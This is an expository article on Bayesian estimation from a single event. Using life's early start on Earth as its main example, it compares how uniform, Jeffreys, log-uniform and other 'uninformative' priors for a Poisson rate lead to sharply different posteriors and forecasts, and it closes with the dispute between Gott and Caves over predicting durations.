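# How the choice of uninformative prior can decide a Bayesian estimate made from one data point

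## What is being estimated, and how does Bayes's theorem estimate it?

Bayesian estimation combines data about an unknown quantity with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what a person believed about the quantity before seeing the data. People who start from different priors usually reach similar estimates once they have plenty of data. With a single event as data, their estimates may stay far apart, and the origin of life is the best-documented case. Biologists know of one origin of life, on Earth, and it came within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming cool enough to support water-based organisms. In 2002 Lineweaver and Davis concluded from that early start, with 95% confidence, that the chance of life arising on an Earth-like planet exceeds 13%. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, used nearly the same model and the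 same fact but could not rule out that life began only once in the history of the universe. Brewer traced the 13% figure to the prior. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, then ran one calculation with three different priors, and the answer to whether life starts easily ranged from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". The question is still debated. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, hold that the early start leaves open the pessimistic possibilities about how easily life starts.

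### Rates and waiting times

The quantity being estimated is a rate, λ (lambda), the expected number of events per unit of time. For origins of life, a convenient unit is the gigayear (Gyr), or one billion years. At a rate of 0.5 per Gyr, life would originate on a suitable planet every two billion years on average. This average waiting time is the inverse of the rate, 1/λ. We can't observe a rate directly, so we need a model to infer it from the events we observe.

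The usual model is a Poisson process, in which events happen at a constant rate and the chance of one in the next stretch of time does not depend on what happened before. Its formulas follow from a simple picture. Cut a period of length t into N short slices, each with a chance λt/N of containing an event. The chance that every slice is empty is (1 − λt/N)^N, and as the slices get finer this approaches e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. So

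P(at least one event by time t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

At a rate of 0.5 per Gyr, the chance of at least one event is 39% within one billion years and 86% within four. When λt is small, this chance is approximately λt, so a rate of 0.001 per Gyr gives a chance of about one in a thousand per billion years. The probability of exactly n events is e^(−λt)(λt)^n/n!.

The formula for "at least one event by t" is also the probability that the first event has arrived by t. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, differentiates it with respect to time to get the density of the waiting time:

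p(t | λ) = λe^(−λt).

This is the exponential distribution. Its density is a probability per unit of time, so multiplying it by the width of a short interval gives the approximate probability that the first event falls in that interval. The density is highest at t = 0 whatever the rate and declines from there, so early events are less remarkable than they look. About 63% of first events arrive before the average waiting time, and nearly 10% arrive within the first tenth of it.

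Modelling the origin of life as a constant-rate process is a simplification. Life presumably emerged through a long chain of chemical steps, perhaps by any of several routes, under changing conditions. Spiegel and Turner treat all of this as a black box described by one number, because they think too little is known to justify anything more elaborate. Brewer instead defends the exponential as the most cautious distribution to adopt when only the average waiting time is known, and says it makes no claim about how often life would arise across a real population of Earths. Either defence can be disputed, but the disagreement over priors would remain, because the people on each side of it use almost the same model.

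### From data back to the rate

A Poisson process gives the probability of the data if the rate is known. Estimation needs the reverse, the probability of each rate now that the data are known. The British cleric Thomas Bayes supplied the link in an essay that appeared after his death. For a continuous quantity such as λ, with data D, the theorem is

p(λ | D) = p(λ) p(D | λ) / ∫ p(λ′) p(D | λ′) dλ′.

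Here p(λ) is the prior density. The factor p(D | λ), considered as a function of λ with the data held fixed, is the likelihood. The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution of λ given the data. The integral in the denominator runs over every possible rate and is a constant that makes the posterior integrate to one. To calculate the posterior, one multiplies the prior density of each rate by the probability of the data at that rate, then divides by this constant.

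Suppose the data are one event, observed at exactly time t. The likelihood is again λe^(−λt), but now t is fixed and λ varies. It peaks at λ = 1/t, where the average wait equals the observed wait. At much slower rates, an event by time t is improbable, and at much faster rates, one would probably have happened sooner. The peak is broad, so a rate ten times slower than 1/t makes the observation only about four times less probable.

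Analysts often summarise a posterior with a credible interval, a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability. In the course chapter *Single Parameter Inference*, Albert analyses 486 website visits over 21 weekdays and finds a 90% probability that the underlying rate lies between 21.56 and 24.89 visits a day.

Some calculations yield no credible interval because the distribution is improper, meaning its density has an infinite total and so gives no probabilities. Equal density for every λ from zero to infinity is an example. Statisticians use improper priors freely, since multiplying by the likelihood often makes the total finite. But if the likelihood levels off at a positive value, the posterior can be improper too. Brewer ran into this problem with the origin of life, and could not state a credible interval for the average waiting time without outside information that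 put an upper limit on it.

When the question is which of two hypotheses to prefer, Bayes's theorem has a simpler form, in odds:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example using mortality. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans died during 2000, so the odds that a randomly chosen American died that year were roughly 0.009 to 1. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived. The Bayes factor is therefore about 10, so learning that the person was at least 75 raises the odds of death to 0.09 to 1, a probability of 8.2%.

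The prior in that calculation is uncontroversial because it is a count of actual deaths in a population. We have no comparable population of planets in which to count how often λ is large. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, point out that the Bayes factor does not depend on the prior odds, so a report can give the Bayes factor and leave the prior odds to the reader. But the Bayes factor itself is free of priors only if each hypothesis fixes the probability of the data, as "λ is 2 per Gyr" does. The hypothesis "λ is more than 1 per Gyr" includes infinitely many rates that give the data different probabilities, and averaging over them requires a prior within the hypothesis. Kass and Raftery list the choice of such priors among the problems that users of Bayes factors face.

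### What happens to a prior when the quantity changes

A person who knows nothing about λ cannot simply give every value the same density, because λ is one of several equally good ways to describe the same unknown, and a density that is even on one scale is uneven on another.

Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, illustrates this with a car journey. Sue has driven 100 miles in between one and two hours, so her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. If every duration between one and two hours is equally likely, the probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But a trip of under an hour and a half means an average speed above 66⅔ miles per hour, and if every speed between 50 and 100 is equally likely, the probability is 2/3.

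The discrepancy comes from the way the two scales stretch against each other. Under the even spread over speed, the band from 90 to 100 miles per hour and the band from 50 to 60 each have probability 0.2. In travel time the fast band covers less than seven minutes, from 60 minutes to just under 67, while the slow band covers twenty, from 100 to 120. The same probability sits in a third of the space, so the density over time must be three times as high, on average, at the fast end. The general rule, for a quantity y that one computes from x, is

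p(y) = p(x) |dx/dy|,

where the last factor measures how much x changes for a small change in y. For Sue's trip the speed is 100/T, the density over speed is 1/50, and the rule gives a density over time of 2/T². That is 2 at one hour and 0.5 at two hours, and the area under it between one hour and an hour and a half is 2/3, as it should be.

The average waiting time is the inverse of the rate λ, so a uniform prior over λ becomes a density over waiting times proportional to one over the waiting time squared, which strongly favours short waits. Brewer used this kind of conversion to show what Lineweaver and Davis had assumed with their uniform prior over the probability of life arising in a 200-million-year step. Converted to waiting times, that prior gives only about a 1% probability to an average wait of more than 20 billion years.

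The likelihood has no such stretching factor. A rate of 0.5 per Gyr and an average wait of two billion years are the same hypothesis, so they give the data the same probability. Two analysts who use the same model and data, and differ only over which scale to treat evenly, therefore disagree only about the prior.

### Why large samples hide the problem and one observation does not

The choice of prior matters very little in ordinary statistical work, and two examples in Albert's notes show why. In both, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior guess and the data. The first example estimates the average height of female students at a university. The prior guess was 65.5 inches, with 90% confidence that the true average lay within two inches of that. The average of 427 students turned out to be 64.71 inches, and the posterior mean was 64.72, because the prior had only about 1.4%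 of the weight. The second example has a single data point, an IQ score of 120 from a test with a standard error of 10 points. The prior is centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 15. It has 31% of the weight, and the posterior mean is 113.8.

For a rate λ, each independent observation multiplies the likelihood by another factor, so n waiting times that add up to S give a likelihood of λ^n e^(−λS), which peaks at n/S. After one event, the data are 1.36 times less probable at twice the peak rate than at the peak, which is weak evidence against the higher rate. After a hundred events, the factor is 1.36^100, or about 20 trillion, and two people would need extremely different priors to still disagree. Gelman and colleagues prove the general result in *Outline of proofs of limit theorems*, an appendix to their textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches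 a normal distribution, centred on the true value if the model is correct and the prior did not exclude that value.

Even with a large sample, the choice of prior can affect the estimate if the data are unexpected. Albert builds two priors for a baseball player's home-run rate that have the same median and 90th percentile but give different probabilities to extreme values. With 23 home runs in 643 at-bats, the two posteriors are nearly identical. With an imaginary 70 in 500, a rate far higher than expected under either prior, they differ clearly, with means of about 0.124 and 0.135 home runs per at-bat.

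So a large sample reduces the influence of the prior to the extent that it concentrates the likelihood on a range of values over which the priors differ little. Gelman and colleagues similarly argue in *Asymptotics and connections to non-Bayesian approaches*, a chapter of the same book, that how far a prior meant to express ignorance can pass as an objective assumption depends on how much information the data contain. Kipping, who reads life's early start more hopefully than Brewer does, agrees that the data on the rate at which life originates are too weak to make estimates from different priors converge.

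Suppose one analyst uses a uniform prior on λ and another uses a prior density proportional to 1/λ. After n events in total time S, the first analyst's posterior is proportional to λ^n e^(−λS) and the second's to λ^(n−1) e^(−λS). Switching from the uniform prior to 1/λ therefore has the same effect as deleting one event from the record while keeping the total time the same. With a hundred events, the two posterior means differ by 1%. With one event, they differ by a factor of two, and the second analyst's posterior is the same as the one the first would have reached after watching for the same length of time and seeing no events.

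## Which priors count as uninformative, and why do they disagree?

The two densities just compared, uniform in λ and proportional to 1/λ, are both standard ways to express ignorance of a rate. They differ because they rest on different ideas of what ignorance requires. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, reviewed about ten methods for constructing such priors and assumed that "noninformative" has no unique definition.

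### Equal probability for equal intervals

Bayes used a uniform prior for the unknown chance of success in a series of trials, and Laplace made the idea a general rule. This rule, now called the principle of indifference or the principle of insufficient reason, assigns equal probabilities to all possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some of them.

The principle needs a list of possibilities, and different lists give different answers. Kass and Wasserman repeat Glenn Shafer's example about life around Sirius. If the possibilities are "life" and "no life", the probability of life is 1/2. If they are "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", it is 1/3. Kass and Wasserman don't think this does much harm in practice when the list is finite, because scientists can usually judge what level of detail is sensible. For a continuous quantity, the answer depends on the choice of scale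 instead, and judgement often helps less.

For example, applying the principle to a rate λ gives the uniform prior. But the average waiting time 1/λ describes the same unknown equally well, and applying the principle to it gives the inverse-uniform prior, whose density over λ is proportional to 1/λ².

Bayes may have had a better argument than the one people usually attribute to him. On the historian Stephen Stigler's reading, which Kass and Wasserman report, Bayes began with something observable: before n trials, every number of successes from 0 to n should be equally probable. That condition, if it holds for every n, implies a uniform prior on the chance of success. Something similar is true of a rate. Averaging the Poisson probability of n events in a period T over a uniform density for λ gives

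∫ e^(−λT)(λT)^n/n! dλ = 1/T,

which is the same for every n. But a count has no upper limit, so the uniform prior on λ gives a million origins of life in the next billion years the same weight as none. Few people who call themselves ignorant about abiogenesis would accept that.

### Ignorance of the unit of time

In *Prior Probabilities*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1968) proposed starting from indifference between problems, meaning that two people who face the same problem with the same information should assign the same prior. He thought indifference between events was the wrong starting point because intuition about which events are alike often fails.

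Jaynes applied this to a Poisson process watched by two observers whose clocks run at different speeds. Suppose one measures in years and the other in centuries. A rate that the first writes as λ is 100λ for the second, or qλ in general. Let f be the first observer's prior density and g the second's. They are describing the same process, so the change-of-variable rule requires f(λ) = q g(qλ). If neither knows anything about the time scale of the process, they are also in the same state of knowledge, so f and g must be the same function. Then

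f(λ) = q f(qλ) for every q.

Setting λ = 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q, so the density is proportional to 1/λ. This is the log-uniform prior, which gives the same probability to rates between 0.001 and 0.01 as to rates between 1 and 10.

Jaynes's argument requires the two densities to be equal, including their constant factor. But the log-uniform prior is improper, and multiplying an improper density by a constant does not change any posterior. Kass and Wasserman note that many more priors qualify if the densities only have to be proportional. In the clock example, every power of λ qualifies, including the uniform prior, which is just as flat in centuries as in years. Jaynes's conclusion therefore needs a further reason to require strict equality.

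Jaynes accepted that complete ignorance of scale is an idealisation. Changing the unit from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy would change any earthly problem, so in practice the log-uniform prior applies over a finite range, and someone has to choose its ends. Kipping tried to fix them by requiring even odds that life would arise in more than half of the replays of Earth's history. That condition determines the upper end once the lower end is given, but it leaves the lower end free, and the posterior turned out to depend heavily on it.

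### Jeffreys's rule and three ways of observing a rate

In 1946 Harold Jeffreys, a physicist, published a rule that gives the same prior whichever scale the analyst starts from. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply an experiment can be expected to distinguish neighbouring values of the unknown:

I(λ) = −E[d² log p(D | λ)/dλ²].

The second derivative measures the curvature of the log-likelihood, and E denotes an average over all the data D that the experiment could produce if λ were the true rate. Jeffreys's rule makes the prior density proportional to √I(λ). If y is another way of expressing x, then I(y) = I(x)(dx/dy)², so √I is multiplied by |dx/dy|, as a density must be when the scale changes. The rule therefore gives equivalent priors for the rate and the waiting time.

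Because the average runs over possible data, the prior depends on how one collects them. The same λ has at least three Jeffreys priors.

If the observer waits for the first event and records its time t, the log-likelihood is log λ − λt. Its second derivative is −1/λ² for every t, so the Fisher information I is 1/λ². The Jeffreys prior is therefore proportional to 1/λ, the same as the log-uniform prior. Wolfram Data Repository's *A Catalog of Jeffreys Priors* gives the equivalent prior for the average waiting time θ, which is proportional to 1/θ.

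If the observer watches for a fixed period T and counts n events, the log-likelihood is n log λ − λT plus terms without λ, and its second derivative is −n/λ². The expected count is λT, so the Fisher information is I = T/λ, and the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√λ.

Finally, suppose the observer records only whether anything happened during T. The chance of a "yes" is f = 1 − e^(−λT). The Fisher information about f in a single yes-or-no observation is 1/(f(1 − f)), and df/dλ = T(1 − f). Converting to λ gives

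I(λ) = T²(1 − f)²/(f(1 − f)) = T²(1 − f)/f = T²/(e^(λT) − 1),

so the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√(e^(λT) − 1). Kipping, who prefers this prior for the origin of life, gives the full density as T/(π√(e^(λT) − 1)). It is a proper distribution, with half its probability below λ = 0.69/T.

The three priors differ because the experiments differ in how accurately they measure slow and fast rates. *Prior distributions*, a chapter in The BUGS Book, a guide to Bayesian software, explains that Jeffreys's rule gives more weight to values where a small change in the unknown makes a large difference to the likelihood. Timing a first event measures every rate with the same proportional accuracy, since the wait is long for slow rates and short for fast ones, so the prior spreads evenly over orders of magnitude. A count over a fixed period measures fast rates with greater proportional accuracy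 because they produce more events, so its prior gives them more weight than the timing prior does. A yes-or-no record can't distinguish a rate that almost guarantees one event from one that almost guarantees fifty, so its prior density falls off exponentially once λT is well above 1. For slow rates, e^(λT) − 1 is close to λT, so this prior has nearly the same shape as the one for counts.

### The reference prior

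José Bernardo arrived at nearly the same priors from a different starting point. Bernardo proposed choosing the prior that leaves the most to learn, meaning the one for which the data can be expected to shift the distribution furthest. The measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior density. For one unknown and n repetitions of the experiment, Kass and Wasserman give the expected gain, when n is large, as

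½ log(n/2πe) + ∫ p(λ) log(√I(λ)/p(λ)) dλ.

The prior affects only the integral, which is largest when p(λ) is proportional to √I(λ). So in well-behaved problems with one unknown, Bernardo's reference prior is the Jeffreys prior.

The reference prior is derived by letting the number of repetitions of the experiment grow without limit. For a finite number of repetitions, the prior that maximises the expected information gain usually puts all its probability on a set of isolated values, and Bernardo and other developers of the method take the limit to avoid that result. An analyst with one observation is therefore using a prior that is optimal for a very large number of observations.

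Jeffreys priors have another justification, which can hold with a single observation. Kass and Wasserman report that one-sided credible intervals from a Jeffreys prior have nearly the right error rate in repeated use, with a discrepancy that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, against 1/√n for other priors. If λ only sets the time scale, as when one times a first event, the error rate is exactly right even at n = 1. An analyst who uses the log-uniform prior, observes an event at t and reports a 95% upper limit of 3/t on λ will be right in 95% of repetitions, whatever the true rate, provided the analyst would have recorded the event however late it came.

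### Why the dependence on the experiment is controversial

Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, which holds that two experiments with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same inferences. Suppose one observer decides to wait for the first event, which comes after exactly two billion years. Another decides to watch for two billion years and counts one event. Their likelihoods, λe^(−2λ) and 2λe^(−2λ), are proportional, so they should draw the same conclusions about λ. But Jeffreys's rule gives them different priors, 1/λ and 1/√λ, so their posteriors differ by a factor of √λ. The observers differ only in what they would have recorded if events had happened at other times.

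Kass and Wasserman show that Jeffreys' rule can also make the order of the data matter. One analyst tosses a biased coin a fixed number of times, applies the Jeffreys prior for that design, and then updates on a second set of tosses that ends at the first head. Another analyst uses the same two sets in the opposite order, and so starts from the Jeffreys prior for tossing until a head appears. Their data are identical, but their posteriors differ by a factor of √p, where p is the chance of heads. With a single fixed prior, the order of independent data does not affect the posterior.

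Bernardo replies to these objections in *Non-informative priors do not exist*, a dialogue published by Irony and Singpurwalla (1997). He agrees with the title to the extent that "any prior reflects some form of knowledge". In his view, a reference prior is a tool for working out what one could conclude if one's prior knowledge were such that the data dominated the result. It does not describe ignorance, and nobody should read an improper one as a probability distribution. The answer depends on the experiment, so one should expect the prior to change with it. He adds that nobody can write down a detailed personal prior for a model with many unknowns, and that a carelessly chosen convenient prior may hide assumptions that decide the outcome.

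The hypothetical reading removes the inconsistency but changes what the result means. Bernardo says in the same dialogue that he would not always bet according to such a posterior, because his own beliefs might be quite different. Someone who asks how probable it is that life starts easily wants to know what to believe, and a conditional statement about a hypothetical person does not answer that question. The point about complex models has little force when λ is the only unknown.

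Kass and Wasserman mention another possible defence, that the choice of design is itself informative. Someone who arranges to count events for a year presumably expects the count to be neither zero nor extremely large. But the origin of life on Earth was not a designed experiment. An analyst can describe the record as the time of a first event or as a "yes" within a habitable period, and Jeffreys's rule gives a different prior for each description.

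### One family, and how far apart its members are

All the priors for λ except the one for yes-or-no records have density proportional to λ^(a−1). The value of a is 1 for the uniform prior, 1/2 for the Jeffreys prior for counts, 0 for the log-uniform prior and −1 for the inverse-uniform prior.

The number a acts as a count of imaginary events. After n events in total time S, the posterior is proportional to λ^(n+a−1) e^(−λS), so lowering a by one has the same effect as removing one event, as in the switch from the uniform prior to 1/λ. Relative to the log-uniform prior, the uniform prior adds one imaginary event, the Jeffreys prior for counts adds half an event, and the inverse-uniform prior removes one.

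Converting from the rate to the waiting time changes a into −a. A uniform prior on the rate is therefore an inverse-uniform prior on the waiting time, and vice versa. Only the log-uniform prior in this family has the same form on both scales.

We can measure how much the members differ before any data arrive by dividing the probability that λ lies between 0.1 and 1 per Gyr by the probability that it lies between 0.001 and 0.01. This ratio is well defined even when the prior is improper. The integral of λ^(a−1) from L to 10L is proportional to L^a, and the lower ends of the two intervals differ by a factor of 100, so the ratio is 100^a.

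The last column of the table uses priors cut off at 0.001 and 1,000 per Gyr, which makes them proper. It gives the probability that life arises more than once per billion years on average.

| Prior | a | Density in λ | Probability of 0.1–1 relative to 0.001–0.01 | Probability that λ > 1, on the range 0.001–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | constant | 100 | 99.9% |
| Jeffreys, for counts | 1/2 | 1/√λ | 10 | 97% |
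| Log-uniform | 0 | 1/λ | 1 | 50% |
| Inverse-uniform | −1 | 1/λ² | 1/100 | 0.1% |

The uniform and inverse-uniform priors both apply the principle of indifference to the same unknown, yet they differ by a factor of 10,000 in the first comparison. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) treats the uniform and Jeffreys priors as the two popular "uninformative" options for a count, and even these differ tenfold.

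The Jeffreys prior for yes-or-no records has no fixed place in the table because it depends on the length of the observation period, T. For T = 1 Gyr, it makes rates from 0.1 to 1 per Gyr about 9 times as probable as rates from 0.001 to 0.01 per Gyr. For T = 5 Gyr, the ratio is about 5.

### Haldane's prior for a proportion

Some analysts of the origin of life work with the fraction f of Earth-like planets on which life arises within a given time, instead of the rate. The usual uninformative priors for an unknown proportion have densities proportional to (f(1 − f))^(a−1), where a = 1 gives the uniform prior, a = 1/2 the Jeffreys prior and a = 0 Haldane's prior.

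Jaynes derived Haldane's prior by imagining a population of people with conflicting beliefs about the probability f of a success. They all receive the same new evidence and update by Bayes's theorem, which multiplies each person's odds by the same factor. Jaynes defined total confusion as the state in which the distribution of beliefs across the population is the same after the evidence as before. Multiplying odds by a constant shifts their logarithm by a constant, and the only density unchanged by every such shift is uniform in the logarithm of the odds. Expressed as a density over f, this is proportional to 1/(f(1 − f)).

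Haldane's prior puts nearly all its weight close to 0 and 1, and Jaynes thought this was right. If one small sample from a jar of an unknown compound dissolves in water, a chemist will conclude at once that the rest would dissolve too. A uniform prior gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next sample dissolves. Under Haldane's prior, the posterior concentrates so heavily near 1 that it is improper. It becomes proper only after at least one success and one failure. Observing one of each turns Haldane's prior into the uniform distribution, so Jaynes read the uniform prior as the state of knowledge of someone who already knows that both outcomes are possible.

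The chemist is confident because samples of one compound are known to tend to behave alike, which is substantial prior information. Without similar knowledge, a near-certain conclusion from one trial is hard to defend.

These priors can be compared with the family above by rewriting them in terms of rates, using f = 1 − e^(−λT). Haldane's prior then has a density proportional to 1/(1 − e^(−λT)), which is close to the log-uniform prior, 1/λ, for slow rates and nearly uniform for fast rates. Its integral diverges at both ends. For slow rates, a prior on f with parameter a always behaves like λ^(a−1).

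A prior that is uninformative about one quantity can also be informative about another that depends on it. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) considers a trial that compares response rates under a drug and a control. Uniform priors on the two rates give their difference a triangular distribution, which implies a one-in-four chance that the drug changes the response rate by more than 50 percentage points. Treatment effects are rarely close to that large.

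### A prior designed to be neutral

One could instead judge priors by the posteriors they produce. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, argued that if a prior favours neither direction, the posterior probability that the true rate is above the observed rate (the number of events divided by the time watched) should be close to 1/2.

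With one event, the standard priors miss this target in both directions. The probability that the true rate exceeds the observed one is about 74% under the uniform prior, 57% under the Jeffreys prior for counts and 37% under the log-uniform prior. Observing for longer does not change these figures if there is still only one event. The choice of prior matters in early clinical trials, where the decision to continue with a drug may depend on whether a posterior probability passes a threshold.

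Kerman's solution was to set a = 1/3. The posterior median is approximately (n + a − 1/3)/S, so this choice makes it approximately equal to the observed rate n/S. After one event, the posterior probability that the true rate is above the observed rate is 51%, and it gets closer to 50% as events accumulate. In the comparison of the two intervals, this prior's ratio is about 4.6, between those of the Jeffreys prior for counts and the log-uniform prior.

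Neutrality in this sense depends on using the median. The posterior mean is (n + a)/S, which equals the observed rate when a = 0, so an analyst who reports means would call the log-uniform prior neutral. The posterior peaks at (n + a − 1)/S, which equals the observed rate when a = 1, so an analyst who reports the peak would choose the uniform prior. Kerman considers all these priors weakly informative and regards the label "noninformative" as a convention.

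### Ignorance or convention

Jeffreys's position moved in the same direction. In 1931 he held that a proposition has only one probability on a given body of data, and that anyone who assigns a different one is wrong. By 1955 he was suggesting that if several methods proved equally good, scientists could choose between them by international agreement, as they had with units of measurement. Kass and Wasserman found in 1996 that this had become the prevailing attitude, and that few statisticians still defended any prior as truly noninformative.

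*Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of an alternative approach to statistical uncertainty, reports that there is still no general consensus about which default priors are right, if any are. *Inferential Models* (2026) accepts that formal priors often give excellent answers, but says the problem is presenting them as objective representations of ignorance.

Choosing a prior by convention is harmless as long as the alternatives would give nearly the same result. Kass and Wasserman think Jeffreys's rules are reasonable when the sample is large, but they call it dangerous to trust any default when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns.

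## How far does one observation move each prior?

If the prior density is proportional to λ^(a−1), the posterior after n events in time t is proportional to λ^(n+a−1) e^(−λt), so a acts as a number of extra events. How much a single real event changes the conclusions depends on a.

To turn this into probabilities, one divides by the integral over all rates, which is Γ(n+a)/t^(n+a). Here Γ is the gamma function, a version of the factorial that also works for fractions, with Γ(k) = (k−1)! when k is a whole number. The posterior is therefore

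p(λ | n, t) = t^(n+a) λ^(n+a−1) e^(−λt) / Γ(n+a).

The posterior is a gamma distribution with shape n + a, mean (n+a)/t and standard deviation √(n+a)/t. The uniform prior has a = 1, so when the record contains one event, the prior and the data each add 1 to the shape.

The table gives the posteriors after one event at t = 1. The unit of time is the observed wait, so a rate of 0.1 means that, on average, such events take ten times as long as this one did.

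| Prior | Shape | Mean of λ | 95% interval for λ | Probability that λ < 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 2 | 0.24 to 5.57 | 0.5% |
| Jeffreys, for counts | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.11 to 4.67 | 2.2% |
| Log-uniform | 1 | 1 | 0.025 to 3.69 | 9.5% |
| Inverse-uniform | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The first three priors give upper limits on the rate that differ by a factor of only 1.5, because e^(−λt) falls so steeply that multiplying it by a power of λ makes little difference. At ten times the rate that makes the event most probable, the event is about 800 times less probable.

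The two posteriors differ much more at slow rates, where the likelihood falls only in proportion to λ. Their lower limits differ by a factor of almost ten. The probability that λ is below 0.01 is 0.005% under the uniform prior and 1% under the log-uniform prior, a ratio of 200 that keeps growing for slower rates. So the prior matters most for judging whether an event that happened once might be extremely rare.

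The inverse-uniform prior does not give a proper posterior after one event. The event turns its density of 1/λ² into λ^(−1) e^(−λ), which behaves like 1/λ near zero, so its integral is infinite. An analyst can make the posterior proper by setting a minimum rate, but the result then depends on that minimum. With a minimum of 0.001, the probability that λ is below 0.1 is 71%. With a minimum of one in a million, it is 86%, and it approaches 100% as the minimum approaches zero.

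These differences mostly disappear as events accumulate. With twenty events in twenty units of time, the posterior mean is 1.05 under the uniform prior and 1 under the log-uniform prior, a difference of 5%, and the 95% intervals are 0.65 to 1.54 and 0.61 to 1.48. Even the inverse-uniform prior now gives a proper posterior, with a mean of 0.95. Relative to the mean, the gap between the uniform and log-uniform estimates shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of events, while the posterior standard deviation shrinks only as 1/√n. The gap equals the standard deviation of the log-uniform posterior after one event, but is less than a quarter of it after twenty.

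### Forecasting the next event

The same calculation gives a forecast of how long the next event will take. If the rate were known, the chance of waiting longer than x would be e^(−λx). Averaging this over the posterior changes the exponent from −λt to −λ(t+x), and the integral gives

P(next wait > x) = (t/(t+x))^(n+a).

After one event at time t, the forecasts are as follows.

| Prior | Next wait longer than t | Next wait longer than 9t | Average next wait |
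|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 1% | t |
| Jeffreys, for counts | 35% | 3.2% | 2t |
| Log-uniform | 50% | 10% | infinite |

If we knew the rate was exactly 1/t, the chance of a wait longer than t would be 37%, and the chance of a wait longer than 9t would be about 0.01%. Very long waits are much more likely in the table because the true rate may be much lower than 1/t.

The log-uniform forecast of 1/2 is attractive when nothing sets a time scale. Two waits produced by the same process are interchangeable, so before seeing either, one should give even odds that the second will be longer, whatever the rate. If one then learns that the first wait was t, but has no idea whether t is long or short for a process of this kind, there is no reason to change those odds. Only the log-uniform prior keeps them even for every t.

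The argument also counts against the uniform prior. A forecaster who used it on many different processes would give a 25% chance each time that the second wait would be longer than the first, but it would be longer in about half the cases. The log-uniform prior would give probabilities that match the actual frequencies for any multiple of t, because the second wait exceeds k times the first with probability 1/(1+k), whatever the rate.

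But this success is an average over all the first waits that could have occurred. For a particular first wait, outside knowledge can show that the forecast is wrong. If buses come about every ten minutes and the first arrives after five seconds, the next wait will almost certainly be longer than five seconds.

### Gott's rule and Caves's objection

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in *Nature* in 1993 as a general rule for predicting how long things will last. If something has already lasted for time t, the rule gives a probability of 1/(1+Y) that it will last for at least another Yt.

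Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, derives the rule from the Copernican principle, the idea that an observer's position is not special. If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 50% chance you are in the first half, in which case its future is longer than its past. There is a 95% chance you are in the middle 95%, in which case its future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott first used this reasoning in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

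Gott also gives a Bayesian version, modelled on a puzzle from Jeffreys. A traveller in an unfamiliar town sees a tram numbered 100 and wants to know how many trams the town has, assuming they are numbered from 1 upwards. Jeffreys used a prior proportional to 1/n for the number of trams n. The chance of seeing tram 100 is 1/n if there are at least 100 trams and zero otherwise, so the posterior is proportional to 1/n² from 100 upwards. This gives a 50% chance of 200 trams or more. As with the rate, the prior largely determines the result after one observation. A prior of 1/n² would have given 25%, and a uniform prior an improper posterior. Gott treats the age of the Berlin Wall like the tram number and its total duration like the number of trams.

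The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objected that the rule is valid only for someone who does not know the age. Caves imagines a large collection of things with random starting times. Of those in progress at a given moment, half are in the first half of their existence, whatever the distribution of total durations. But learning the age of one of them rules out every total duration shorter than that age and leaves the relative probabilities of the longer ones unchanged. The prediction of how much longer it will last then depends on the prior over durations.

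The rule can fail badly when the age is known, as several of Caves's examples show. Under the rule, a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday would have a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Someone who knows that a 30-minute timer has been running for 20 minutes would have to give a probability of 2/3 that at least ten minutes remain, even though exactly ten remain.

In 1999 Caves also collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six dogs older than ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance, so Gott should have expected to gain $3,000 overall, but he declined. Caves (2008) reported in a follow-up, *Predicting future duration from present age*, that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

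Gott replies that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that the rule applies to a random dog or to all 24. He cites a test on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his *Nature* article appeared. The 95% interval was correct for 295 of the 312 whose time in office had been settled, or 94.6%. This result does not resolve the dispute, because Caves agrees that the rule works on average for a sample chosen without regard to age. They disagree about applying it to a single case whose age is known, as Gott did with the Berlin Wall.

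The disagreement can be restated as a question of how many events an observed age counts as. Suppose durations are exponential with an unknown ending rate λ. For Caves, an age of t means only that no ending has occurred in time t, so n = 0 and the forecast formula gives (t/(t+x))^a. This matches Gott's rule only if a = 1, which is the uniform prior on λ. Caves reaches the equivalent condition directly, as a prior on the total duration T proportional to 1/T².

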